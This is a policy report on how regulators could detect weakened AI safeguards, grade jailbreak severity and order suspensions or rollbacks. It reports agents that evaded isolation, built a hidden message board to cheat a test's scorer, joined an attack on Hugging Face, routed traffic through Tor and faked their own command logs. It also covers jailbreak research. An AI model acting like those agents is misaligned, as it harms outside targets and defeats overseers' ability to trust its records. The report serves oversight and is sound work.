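AISI was also slow to notice its own agents' behaviour, which began on 25 July. It found out on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped the runs within an hour of noticing. It had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, and is now introducing one.

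### METR's six days inside OpenAI

Evaluators placed inside a company could learn of a change before customers receive it and ask the staff responsible why they made it. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting such embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An investigation inside OpenAI that summer gives some idea of what they could learn and what a company could still keep from them.

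METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack. The attack began in a test called ExploitGym, where agents must break into software using one particular flaw. Many of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had set up an unauthorised message board inside a software store they all shared. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, largely about how to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

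OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on this prototype. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but with its cyber classifiers off. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT's safeguards had weakened, and more about how long bad behaviour can continue inside a company without outsiders knowing. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack.

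OpenAI gave the investigators generous access in some respects. Over three visits, they received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited written reasoning, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

But OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates it covered, and the agreed scope left out how well the safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated OpenAI's systems, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The investigators couldn't question the research prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated, or take data directly from the company's systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from the cases it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

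The choice of transcripts affected how well METR understood the attack. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI used a simpler search, for agents that had used the message board, and added nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR says that the return visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise its report significantly. An authority that had to accept the first selection would have understood the attack less well and could not easily have discovered this.

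Even complete logs may be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record, so that it showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, but it can't rule out better ones. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR acknowledges that this model, which had taken part in the attack, made mistakes and could have misled them.

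METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, partly because OpenAI kept adding data when the investigators asked for it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US air-crash investigator. METR also wants more access than it received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. METR proposes that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data.

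An invited evaluator also has reason to stay on good terms with its host. METR says that it didn't want to discourage companies from sharing information and that this affected how it drafted and edited some of the report, though it stands by its conclusions. An authority could get information from embedded evaluators, but it would need its own legal rights to pursue questions that a company prefers to leave out.

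### The minimum an authority needs

To detect a weakened safeguard reliably, an authority needs to compare the current service with an earlier one. This requires, at a minimum, notice of changes, a frozen reference version, a secret test set, access to logs, and the right to test the live service unannounced.

The provider should notify the authority whenever it changes a safeguard in a way that could let more dangerous requests through. The notice can be short, as long as it covers what changed, when and why, and the results of the provider's own tests. The provider should send the notice before any planned loosening, but it should be free to fix a newly discovered jailbreak first and report the fix afterwards.

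The frozen reference version is a copy of the service as it stood when the provider gave its guarantee. It has to include the weights, the classifiers, the model's standing instructions and the settings, because the guarantee depends on all of them. It also has to be runnable. METR couldn't query OpenAI's deactivated prototype, for example, even though it still existed.

The authority then sends the same requests to the frozen and live versions. If the frozen version lets through 10 out of 1,000 dangerous requests and the live version lets through 30, the safeguard has weakened on that test, regardless of what the company wrote in its release notes. The company must not see the requests, or it could train the model or classifier to handle them without improving anything else. Some will leak over time, but the authority can replace them and still compare the two versions by testing both on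 the new requests.

Logs cover what a prepared test can't, such as a new kind of attack spreading among real users. The most useful records for routine checks are the history of changes to each safeguard and the share of requests it blocks. A sudden fall in that share gives the authority a reason to check whether the safeguard has weakened, although users may simply be making fewer dangerous requests.

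Finally, the authority should be able to test the live service without warning, through accounts that look like any other customer's. Otherwise the provider could serve its inspectors a stricter version than the public gets. The law would have to allow testers to send dangerous requests from these accounts. If the provider's misuse monitoring closes the accounts, the authority learns that this safeguard works.

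The European Commission can already demand much of this access under Article 92 once it has grounds to evaluate a model. But no general rule requires a provider to announce every loosened safeguard or keep a working copy of the old service, so the Commission might have no earlier version to compare with the current one.

### Privacy and security objections

The strongest objection is to letting a government agency read the logs. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and they may not want an agency to see those conversations. Removing names isn't enough, because the details of a conversation can identify the person who wrote it. A government could also misuse the access to find its critics.

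Routine checks can avoid most of this problem by using totals and change records, which contain no conversations. When the authority is investigating a particular incident, it could record its reason and then read a limited sample of conversations on the company's premises. The law could forbid it to pass anything to the police or immigration services except in defined emergencies. Some intrusion would remain, because finding out how an attacker got past a safeguard sometimes requires reading what the attacker wrote.

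Companies can also object that each new copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and that a list of dangerous questions the model will answer could help an attacker. The authority doesn't need its own copy of the weights, because the provider can keep the frozen version on its own secure servers and give the authority a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if anyone alters them. The authority must protect its questions and results, and it should keep notices of changes confidential until the provider has repaired any fault.

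A drawback of this arrangement is that the provider would run the frozen version and could record the questions. The authority could ask the provider to switch off logging, as the Commission can under its procedural rules. It could also reserve some questions for the live service. AISI's agents reached real people from a government research system, so an authority that tests agents should also restrict their internet access and watch them as they work.

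## Deciding whether the weakening is serious enough to act

When more of an authority's test requests start getting past a system's safeguards, the authority has to decide whether to act. It needs to know whether the failure rate has really risen, whether the failures give anyone a dangerous ability they lacked before, and whether waiting would do more harm than acting. Statistics can settle most disputes about the failure rate. The danger and the harm from waiting are much harder to judge, and a determined company could dispute both for months.

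### Whether the failure rate has risen

In an invented example, the authority draws 300 dangerous requests at random from its secret test set when a model goes on sale, and the model's safeguards fail to block 3 of them, a failure rate of 1%. Some months later it draws another 300, and the safeguards fail to block 12, or 4%.

Chance affects both results, so the authority should calculate a 95% confidence interval for each. If a test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The Wilson method, which works well for small counts, gives 0.3% to 2.9% for the test at release and 2.3% to 6.9% for the later one. These ranges overlap slightly, but the true rate may still have changed, so the authority should test the difference directly.

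If the true rate had stayed the same, the best estimate of it would be 15 failures in 600 attempts, or 2.5%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two such tests, would then be √(0.025 × 0.975 × 2/300), or about 1.275 percentage points. The observed difference of 3 points is about 2.35 times the standard error (the z-score). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. An exact calculation, which is more reliable with so few failures, gives about 3%. Both are below the conventional 5% cut-off, so the authority has reasonable evidence that the safeguard has weakened.

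If an authority uses this cut-off for 20 tests of safeguards that haven't changed, it should expect about one false alarm. It should therefore repeat an alarming test with fresh requests before accusing anyone. Small tests also miss real changes. With 300 attempts on each version, the authority would detect a doubling from 1% to 2% only about one time in six. It would need about 2,300 attempts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

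A perfect result in a small test is weak evidence that a safeguard works. If 1% of attempts get through on average, the chance that the safeguard blocks all of n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. A provider therefore needs about 299 attempts, all blocked, before it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If it reports that all of 50 attempts were blocked, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the same confidence level.

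These calculations work only if the authority grades both tests the same way. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, uses the same evaluators to compare a model's normal behaviour with its behaviour under attack. The graders also need to read the answers, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give an answer too vague or wrong to help anyone.

The authority must also decide which requests the safeguard ought to block. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It tries to block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. It expects to allow many "low-risk dual use" requests and intends to allow all benign ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes updates that made the biology classifier block far fewer benign requests than at launch.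 An authority that counted every newly answered biology question as a failure would record a large weakening, even if the classifier still blocked as many dangerous questions as before.

### Why a 99% block rate is less reassuring than it sounds

Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

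Real attempts aren't independent, so the 63% figure is probably too low for a skilled attacker, who can reword a failed prompt and can often reuse a successful technique for the next hundred requests. It is probably too high for a clumsy attacker who keeps repeating a prompt that the classifier recognises, because every attempt may fail and the provider may close the account after ten tries.

Attackers also invent new methods. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak in its defences. The next month, UK AISI developed an automated method that learns from a model's responses to improve its attacks and needs no access to the model's internal workings. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5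 within six hours. It also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, though Anthropic says nobody has found a universal one for that model. These results come from different systems, so they don't measure a decline in any one of them, but they show how quickly a long record of failed attacks can become out of date.

An authority should measure how many hours a skilled team needs to find a new way past the safeguard, as well as how often known attacks succeed. If the team needed 40 hours at release and now needs 4, the safeguard may have weakened, or the team may have learned better methods. To find out which, the team should use its new methods on the frozen reference version. If that also takes 4 hours, the update didn't cause the drop, but the public is no safer than if it had.

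### How the severity scale works

A safeguard's failures matter only if the model can provide something dangerous. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, therefore considers both a model's capability and how often it complies with requests. It applies thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance to four models, but presents these numbers as arbitrary illustrations.

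Anthropic has proposed a more detailed scale for cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it has been drafting with other technology companies. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
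|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do as much | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
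| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it because one of the model's answers is dangerous enough by itself, because the jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, or because it becomes worse when combined with another open flaw. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop there and assign CJS-0.

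*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two examples of how the company rates jailbreaks. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while help with a basic database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Suppose, as a harder case, that a provider loosens its cyber classifier and a researcher then finds a wording that makes the model write working attacks on one kind of flaw in hospital software. The capability gain is 4, because no other available tool can do this and the results would save even experts a great deal of time. Breadth is fairly low, because the technique works on several products but only one kind of flaw. Ease is high, because it usually works on the first try. Discoverability is 0, because the researcher needed months to find it and told only the provider. The total would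 probably put the jailbreak somewhere in the middle of the scale.

If someone then posts the jailbreak's wording online, its discoverability rises to the maximum and its level may rise too, although the model and its classifier haven't changed. But if a rival releases a widely available model that will write the same attacks for anyone who asks, the capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0, even though the hospitals are in more danger than they were at the start.

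The scale also doesn't measure whether a safeguard has weakened. A jailbreak that has worked since launch gets the same score as one that began to work after yesterday's update. An authority would need to score the flaw and, separately, compare the system before and after the update. It would need a different scale for biological weapons, or for a chatbot that encourages users' delusions.

### The comparison with other models

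Comparing a model with its rivals is useful because suspending it does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have given attackers something valuable, but one that finds it today gives them nothing new because every scanner can detect it.

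But if every company can point to the others, safety can decline across the whole market without any company failing the test. Suppose five providers all block requests for help with a certain kind of attack. One starts to answer a few of them, and the authority decides that the change is too small to matter. The second provider then relaxes its own classifier to match, and can truthfully say that this gives attackers nothing new. Eventually all five answer such requests, and attackers can do something they couldn't do a year earlier. Suspending any one provider would achieve almost nothing, because attackers would switch to another, so none of them seems to be the problem.

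The guarantee behind Fable 5's cyber safeguards already changes in this way. Anthropic tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those other models improve, the guarantee covers fewer vulnerabilities, even if Anthropic never changes the classifier.

A fixed standard would have the opposite problem, because it would treat a model's ability to find Log4Shell as a serious danger forever. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that today's advanced cyber capability may become commonplace defensive practice. The authority could solve this by comparing the model with what was available when the provider gave its guarantee, to find out what has been lost, and with what is available now, to find out whether suspending this one model would help. If much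 has been lost but suspending one model wouldn't help, the authority should deal with all the providers at once. It should change the older baseline only through a public decision that gives reasons.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scoring method, treats a shared weakness as more serious, so a technique that breaks ten models is rated more dangerous than one that breaks a single model. 0DIN measures how many safeguards the technique defeats, whereas Anthropic measures whether attackers can already get the same result elsewhere. A technique that worked on every model on the market could therefore score very high with 0DIN and zero for capability gain with Anthropic, if the assessor counted the other models as available tools. 0DIN's approach is better for spotting a problem across the industry, and Anthropic's is better for deciding whether to suspend a particular model.

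### Who should do the grading

Anthropic published the scale just after using the same kind of comparison to defend Fable 5. The bypass that led to the suspension would provide no capability gain and rate only CJS-0 by Anthropic's own test results. This is a reason not to let the company apply the criterion alone, though it doesn't make the criterion wrong.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale but object that laboratories grade reports about their own models, often against secret criteria. Companies boast when their models withstand outside testing, so they have a reason to understate a successful attack. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and he reports that laboratories dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for repairs. He and Barton-Cooper want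 companies to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders should have to sign off on the decision, and it should appear in published statistics. Eventually, they want a third-party clearinghouse to grade the reports. Organisations like FAR.AI might gain work from such a body, but laboratories do have a conflict of interest when they grade reports about their own models.

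Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same credibility problem and favors having an existing standards group such as OWASP run the scale. Its author helped found OWASP's competing system, along with representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

The article's more useful criticism comes from the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. For years the US government used these scores to decide how quickly agencies had to repair flaws. But the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the score-based deadlines with a broader decision method. Similarly, a jailbreak could get the same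 CJS score in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's servers, even though it is far more dangerous in the agent.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency make the assessment. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry, and judge how widely it works, how dangerous its results are and how many people could obtain it. They would also check whether it works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task by an AI agent, which addresses part of Resilient Cyber's objection. The assessment would be independent of the companies but not of the president, who could still press both agencies for a convenient answer.

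Even a better grader wouldn't settle when a government should step in, because the published draft doesn't set a severity level for that. Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, but acknowledged in June 2026 that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

### Whether waiting costs more than acting

A simple rule for an urgent case is to suspend the model during the review if p × H exceeds C. Here p is the chance that the weakness is dangerous, H is the harm the suspension would prevent if the weakness is dangerous, and C is the loss from interrupting the service.

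Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ten-day suspension would cost the provider and its customers $200 million (C). The authority thinks there is a 5% chance (p) that the weakness is dangerous, in which case attackers would do $10 billion of damage (H) during those ten days if the model stayed available. The expected damage is $500 million, which is more than the suspension would cost, so the authority should suspend the model. It should do so whenever p is greater than C/H, which is 2% here.

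But if the provider's engineers look at the same evidence and put the chance at 1%, the expected harm is only $100 million, and the model should stay on sale. The same is true if the authority keeps its 5% but an economist puts the damage at $2 billion. Honest, competent people could disagree this much because there is no long record of comparable attacks from which to calculate the true figures. Later events may not reveal them either. If the authority suspends the model, nobody learns what attackers would have done. If it doesn't and nothing happens, both the 5% and the 1% estimates remain plausible, since each made that outcome likely.

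The losses from interrupting service are easier to check, because sales and contracts leave records, although the provider has a reason to exaggerate them. Interruption may also reduce safety, since some customers use these models to repair their own software. If good substitutes exist, interruption disrupts customers less but also prevents less harm, because both customers and attackers can switch to another model. A provider that claims its model is irreplaceable for customers but no more useful to attackers than rival models should have to explain how both can be true.

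If the authority fears a biological attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, it should suspend the model even if the chance of the attack is just above 0.02%. But the same reasoning could justify suspending almost any model if the authority imagines a big enough disaster. The authority should therefore have to describe how the weakness could lead to the disaster and show evidence for the main steps, such as expert confirmation that the model's answers would work.

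Quick testing can resolve some of these disagreements. Suppose a two-day test correctly flags 90% of dangerous weaknesses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the test flags this weakness, the authority's 5% estimate rises to about 32% and the provider's 1% to about 8%. Both estimates are above the 2% threshold, so both parties should agree to suspend the model. If the test doesn't flag it, the estimates fall to about 0.6% and 0.1%, and both should agree to keep the model on sale. They could still disagree if they estimated the harm differently. If the harm were $2 billion, the threshold would be 10%, and the flagged result would convince the authority but not the provider. The test's error rates are also uncertain, but people can check them on safeguards with known faults.

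### Fixed thresholds and the October 2026 simulation

A regulator could avoid estimating these probabilities by acting automatically when incidents reach a certain rate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market with such a regulator, six AI providers, an evaluator, a media outlet, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers. Each run covered 40 simulated months. In some runs, language models made the strategic decisions for the providers, the regulator and the investors, while in others fixed rules did.

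The regulator's low, medium and high responses began at incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The regulator could issue advice, demand safety disclosures, order audits and impose sanctions. An audit made the provider's research 15% less efficient for three months but could not block a model from the market.

The simulation doesn't show whether these thresholds are good. The code contains a stricter regulator and a more permissive one, but Dave and colleagues report no runs with either. They were studying what happens when evaluators keep their test questions secret. In the runs led by language models, secrecy narrowed the gap between providers' test scores and customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests. It widened the gap on the other three, where the secret questions gave more credit for skills in which the providers were already strong. The modest warning for an authority is that replacing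 its questions can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

In the paper's example simulation, the leading provider had a critical incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month. The regulator ordered an audit five months later. One simulated run is no evidence of how fast a real regulator would move, and Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, not predictions. But any trigger that counts incidents can only take effect after incidents happen. It might work for a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, because cases would accumulate while most of the harm was still preventable. It is a poor trigger for a loosened biological-weapons classifier, because the first incident could be catastrophic.

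## Choosing a measure and checking that it was carried out

The California panel that proposed an emergency shutdown power in November 2026 wants officials to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The same rule makes sense when an authority responds to a weakened safeguard with an order milder than a shutdown. It is hard to apply, because a seemingly mild measure can break a hospital's software, and even a seemingly strict one can fail to remove the threat.

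### From a report to a withdrawal

The table lists the main measures, roughly from mildest to strongest. The times are rough estimates for a prepared company, except for the return to an earlier version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours in 2025.

| Measure | How the company does it | Time | Harmless use lost | How an outsider checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a report | Sends test results, settings and change records | Days | None | Compares the report with logs and its own tests |
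| Warn users | Posts a notice in the app and emails business customers | Hours | Little | Holds ordinary accounts and waits for the notice |
| Require a repair by a date | Chooses its own fix, such as retraining | Days to weeks | Depends on the fix | Repeats a secret test before and after |
| Tighten a classifier | Lowers the score at which it blocks a request | Hours; weeks for a new classifier | Legitimate requests that resemble dangerous ones | Sends both dangerous and harmless requests |
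| Switch off one function | Makes its servers refuse, for example, web browsing | Minutes to hours | Products that need the function | Tries the function through every route |
| Limit access to vetted users | Accepts requests only from listed accounts | Hours if a list exists | Everyone else's use | Tries an unlisted account and audits the list |
| Slow the service | Caps each account's requests per hour | Minutes to hours | Large jobs and busy products | Sends requests until the cap applies |
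| Return to an earlier version | Loads the old version and redirects requests to it | About a day | Improvements made since | Compares answers with a frozen copy |
| Suspend | Refuses all requests but keeps the model stored | Hours | All use, for a time | Sends requests through every route and region |
| Withdraw | Ends sales and removes the model from partners' catalogues | Days to months | All use, permanently | Makes the same checks and inspects partners' records |

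*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes many of these measures as tools that a company can combine. For example, a company could allow outside auditors but not other customers to retrain a model, or limit agents' autonomy only where the stakes are high. The paper also suggests that some restrictions should start automatically, because a fast failure could do damage before managers meet to discuss it.

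The order of the table is approximate, since a measure's strength depends on the danger. Suppose 1% of an attacker's requests get past the safeguards, and the provider cuts each account from 1,000 requests a day to 50. The attacker's expected successes fall from ten a day to one every two days, but an attacker who uses 20 accounts can still expect ten a day. Slowing the service helps against harm that requires many successful requests, such as fraudulent messages to thousands of people, but does very little if a single answer is enough, as it might be with instructions for making a pathogen.

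Switching off a provider's function can also leave customers with other ways to do the same thing. A provider may disable its own tool for running code, but many customers have written software that runs the model's code on their own machines. An order meant to stop the model from acting has to cover that software too, and the provider may not know about all of it.

A suspension is fairly easy to confirm from outside, because testers only have to check that their requests fail. To check a repair, they should repeat the original attack and also try reworded versions, since a company could block one phrase and leave the technique working. They should also send harmless requests, because a company could otherwise pass the test by refusing nearly everything.

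A return to an earlier version is harder to confirm. A cryptographic fingerprint of the stored files shows that the company still has the old version, but not that this version is answering customers. To check that, testers can send the same prompts to the frozen copy and the live service, with randomness turned off, and compare the answers. The answers may differ slightly even if the versions are the same, because different chips can produce slightly different results, but the differences between two versions would usually be much larger.

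### Repairs that cause new problems

An earlier version may have flaws that the update fixed. Suppose an update raises the share of dangerous biology requests that get through from 1% to 4%, but also blocks a jailbreak and cuts the share of dangerous cyber requests that get through from 8% to 1%. Restoring the earlier version would return the biology rate to 1%, but it would also bring back the jailbreak and the 8% cyber rate.

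If the fault is in the biology classifier, the company can restore only that classifier and keep the rest of the update. This isn't possible if the fault is in the model itself, as it was when OpenAI's update made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company could then run the old model behind the newest classifiers, but it would have to test the combination first, because nobody has used the two together. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company may need to remove several earlier versions if it can't tell which of them share the fault.

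A stricter classifier creates a different problem by blocking more harmless requests, which vastly outnumber dangerous ones. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million cybersecurity requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Tightening the classifier raises the share of dangerous requests it blocks from 95% to 99%, or 40 more a day. It also raises the share of harmless requests it blocks from 1% to 3%, or almost 20,000 more a day. The service therefore blocks about 500 additional harmless requests for each additional dangerous one.

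That tradeoff may be justified if one of the 40 could shut down a power grid, but some of the 20,000 come from people trying to repair the same grid's software. The provider can give vetted defenders a looser setting, much as Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos 5. Large security firms would probably pass the vetting easily, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software might not, even though attackers look for flaws in that kind of software. An order to tighten a classifier should therefore require a quick way to apply for the looser setting and set a date for reviewing how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

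### Customers who can't simply lose the service

Microsoft removed its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta removed Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on either model by then. They worry that companies will become less willing to remove models as more customers build on them. Delay also makes an authority less willing to suspend a model, because each month in service adds customers whom the suspension would harm.

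One solution is to exempt customers whose work is critical. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company discovers that criminals and political groups are misusing agents built on its model. The company limits hourly requests for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. In another scenario, attackers have a way past the model's filters and could break into approved accounts, so the company suspends the model for those customers too.

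An exemption is safest when a customer uses the model narrowly. A hospital program that sends the model a fixed instruction and a patient's notes gives an attacker few opportunities, while a chatbot on the hospital's website accepts anything a visitor types. The authority could exempt the program and suspend the chatbot.

If the authority can't make an exemption, the hospital needs something to fall back on, such as an older model, a rival's model or its own staff. The rival's model may be unreliable in a large shutdown, because thousands of customers would switch to it at once. Staff can take over only if the hospital still employs enough people who know how to do the work. A bank that uses the model to screen payments has the same problem.

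The provider also has to stop every copy of the service. Amazon and Google run Claude models for their own cloud customers, so an order that reached only Anthropic's servers would leave the models available elsewhere. The order should list the known ways to access the service and require the provider to declare any others. The authority can then test whether the service has stopped, using accounts with each cloud company and in each region. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes that the law require a working means of stopping an agent at every place where someone could halt it, because an agent may combine one company's model with another's servers and a third company's tools.

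Agents can also be in the middle of a task when access ends. An agent moving a shop's records to a new database might have deleted half of the old entries but not yet written the new ones. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a set order. For ordinary agents, the provider could block new tasks, give those in progress a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point, save the records and then cut access.

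An agent that is attacking someone should not be given those few minutes. The provider should first cancel the passwords and digital keys that let the agent use other systems, even if this leaves its task in a mess. The provider also has to look for anything the agent left behind elsewhere, such as the reusable accounts in UK AISI's tests.

### What a company needs before the order arrives

Most of this work is impossible to improvise in an afternoon. Before an authority can expect a company to obey an urgent order, the company needs:

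- separate controls for each function, customer group and region, so that it doesn't have to switch everything off to stop one thing;
- an earlier version that it can run at full scale, with enough computing power set aside for it;
- a current list of every cloud partner and reseller that serves the model;
- contracts that let it interrupt the service, and that oblige its partners to do the same;
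- a register of critical customers and their tested fallbacks;
- staff on duty at all hours who have the authority to act and don't have to find the chief executive first.

The law rarely requires such preparations. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when the system could run again. He also found that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

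He then used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of them, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, agents and systems that cause physical harm mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while for harms such as fraud, mostly nobody had the legal authority to do so. The exact percentage may be off because language models did the classifying, but the pattern suggests that a legal power to stop agents would often be useless without a duty to build in the means of stopping them.

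California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to promptly carry out a full shutdown, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Newsom's panel now wants large developers to demonstrate this ability, CalMatters reports. According to Al Bayan, the panel would have companies write shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training, autonomous agents and access to systems. Independent technical bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

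That last test matters because the aim, as Wiblin describes it in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, is a kill switch that a company's own AI can't compromise. A company can't be sure of this if its models write and run the software behind the switch, so the controls should work without the model's help.

Drills could show whether all this works. The authority might call without warning on a Sunday night and tell the company to switch off web browsing for a set of test accounts on every cloud service. It would then record when the last test request succeeded, which is more informative than when the first server stopped. In other drills, the company could serve the earlier version to 1% of users for an hour, or cut off agents working on imitation databases and check what condition the databases are left in.

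These small exercises don't prove that a company could stop a service with hundreds of millions of users. A full-scale test on the main model would be too disruptive, but companies regularly retire old models. On the retirement date, when customers have moved to other models, the authority could order a complete emergency shutdown and search for any remaining way to access the old one. Restoring the service is also worth practising, because a company that doubts it can restore service quickly has more reason to resist an order.

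### How falling capital triggers action against a bank

American bank supervision guards against a regulator seeing trouble but hesitating to act. Under prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991, restrictions begin when a bank's capital falls below set levels, even if the bank insists that it will recover. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything and repaid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do.

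The table shows the levels for national banks and federal savings associations in June 2026, from eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013). The first three ratios divide progressively narrower definitions of capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio divides the second definition, tier 1 capital, by unweighted total assets.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio | Main automatic consequences |
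|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No payouts that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Limits on growth and expansion; a recovery plan within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Limits on senior executives' pay as well |
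| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | – | Limits on activities and some debt payments as well; a deadline for closure |

A bank falls into one of the two middle categories of undercapitalization if it misses any of the ratios. It becomes critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity, a measure close to tier 1 capital, is 2% of total assets or less. The very largest banks must also meet an additional leverage ratio, and some community banks can use a simpler test.

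Govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the governing statute, requires a regulator to put a bank under the control of a receiver or conservator within 90 days of the bank becoming critically undercapitalized. The regulator can do something else only if it documents why that would be better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, agrees. The regulator must make that decision again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it reached that level, the regulator must appoint a receiver, unless the bank is solvent and improving and the heads of both agencies certify it as viable.

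An AI authority could usefully copy how this deadline works. The regulator can still allow more time, but it has to give its reasons in writing and persuade another agency. If an AI company missed the date for repairing a dangerously weak safeguard, a suspension could follow unless the authority explained in writing why it should not.

### Why no measure yet works like a capital ratio

The obvious measure for an AI model is the share of dangerous requests in a secret test set that get past its safeguards. Restrictions might begin at 2% and a suspension at 10%. These thresholds would look more precise than they are, because the share depends heavily on which requests the authority picks. Banks follow common accounting rules, so a capital ratio of 8% means much the same at two banks, but no such rules exist for choosing dangerous requests.

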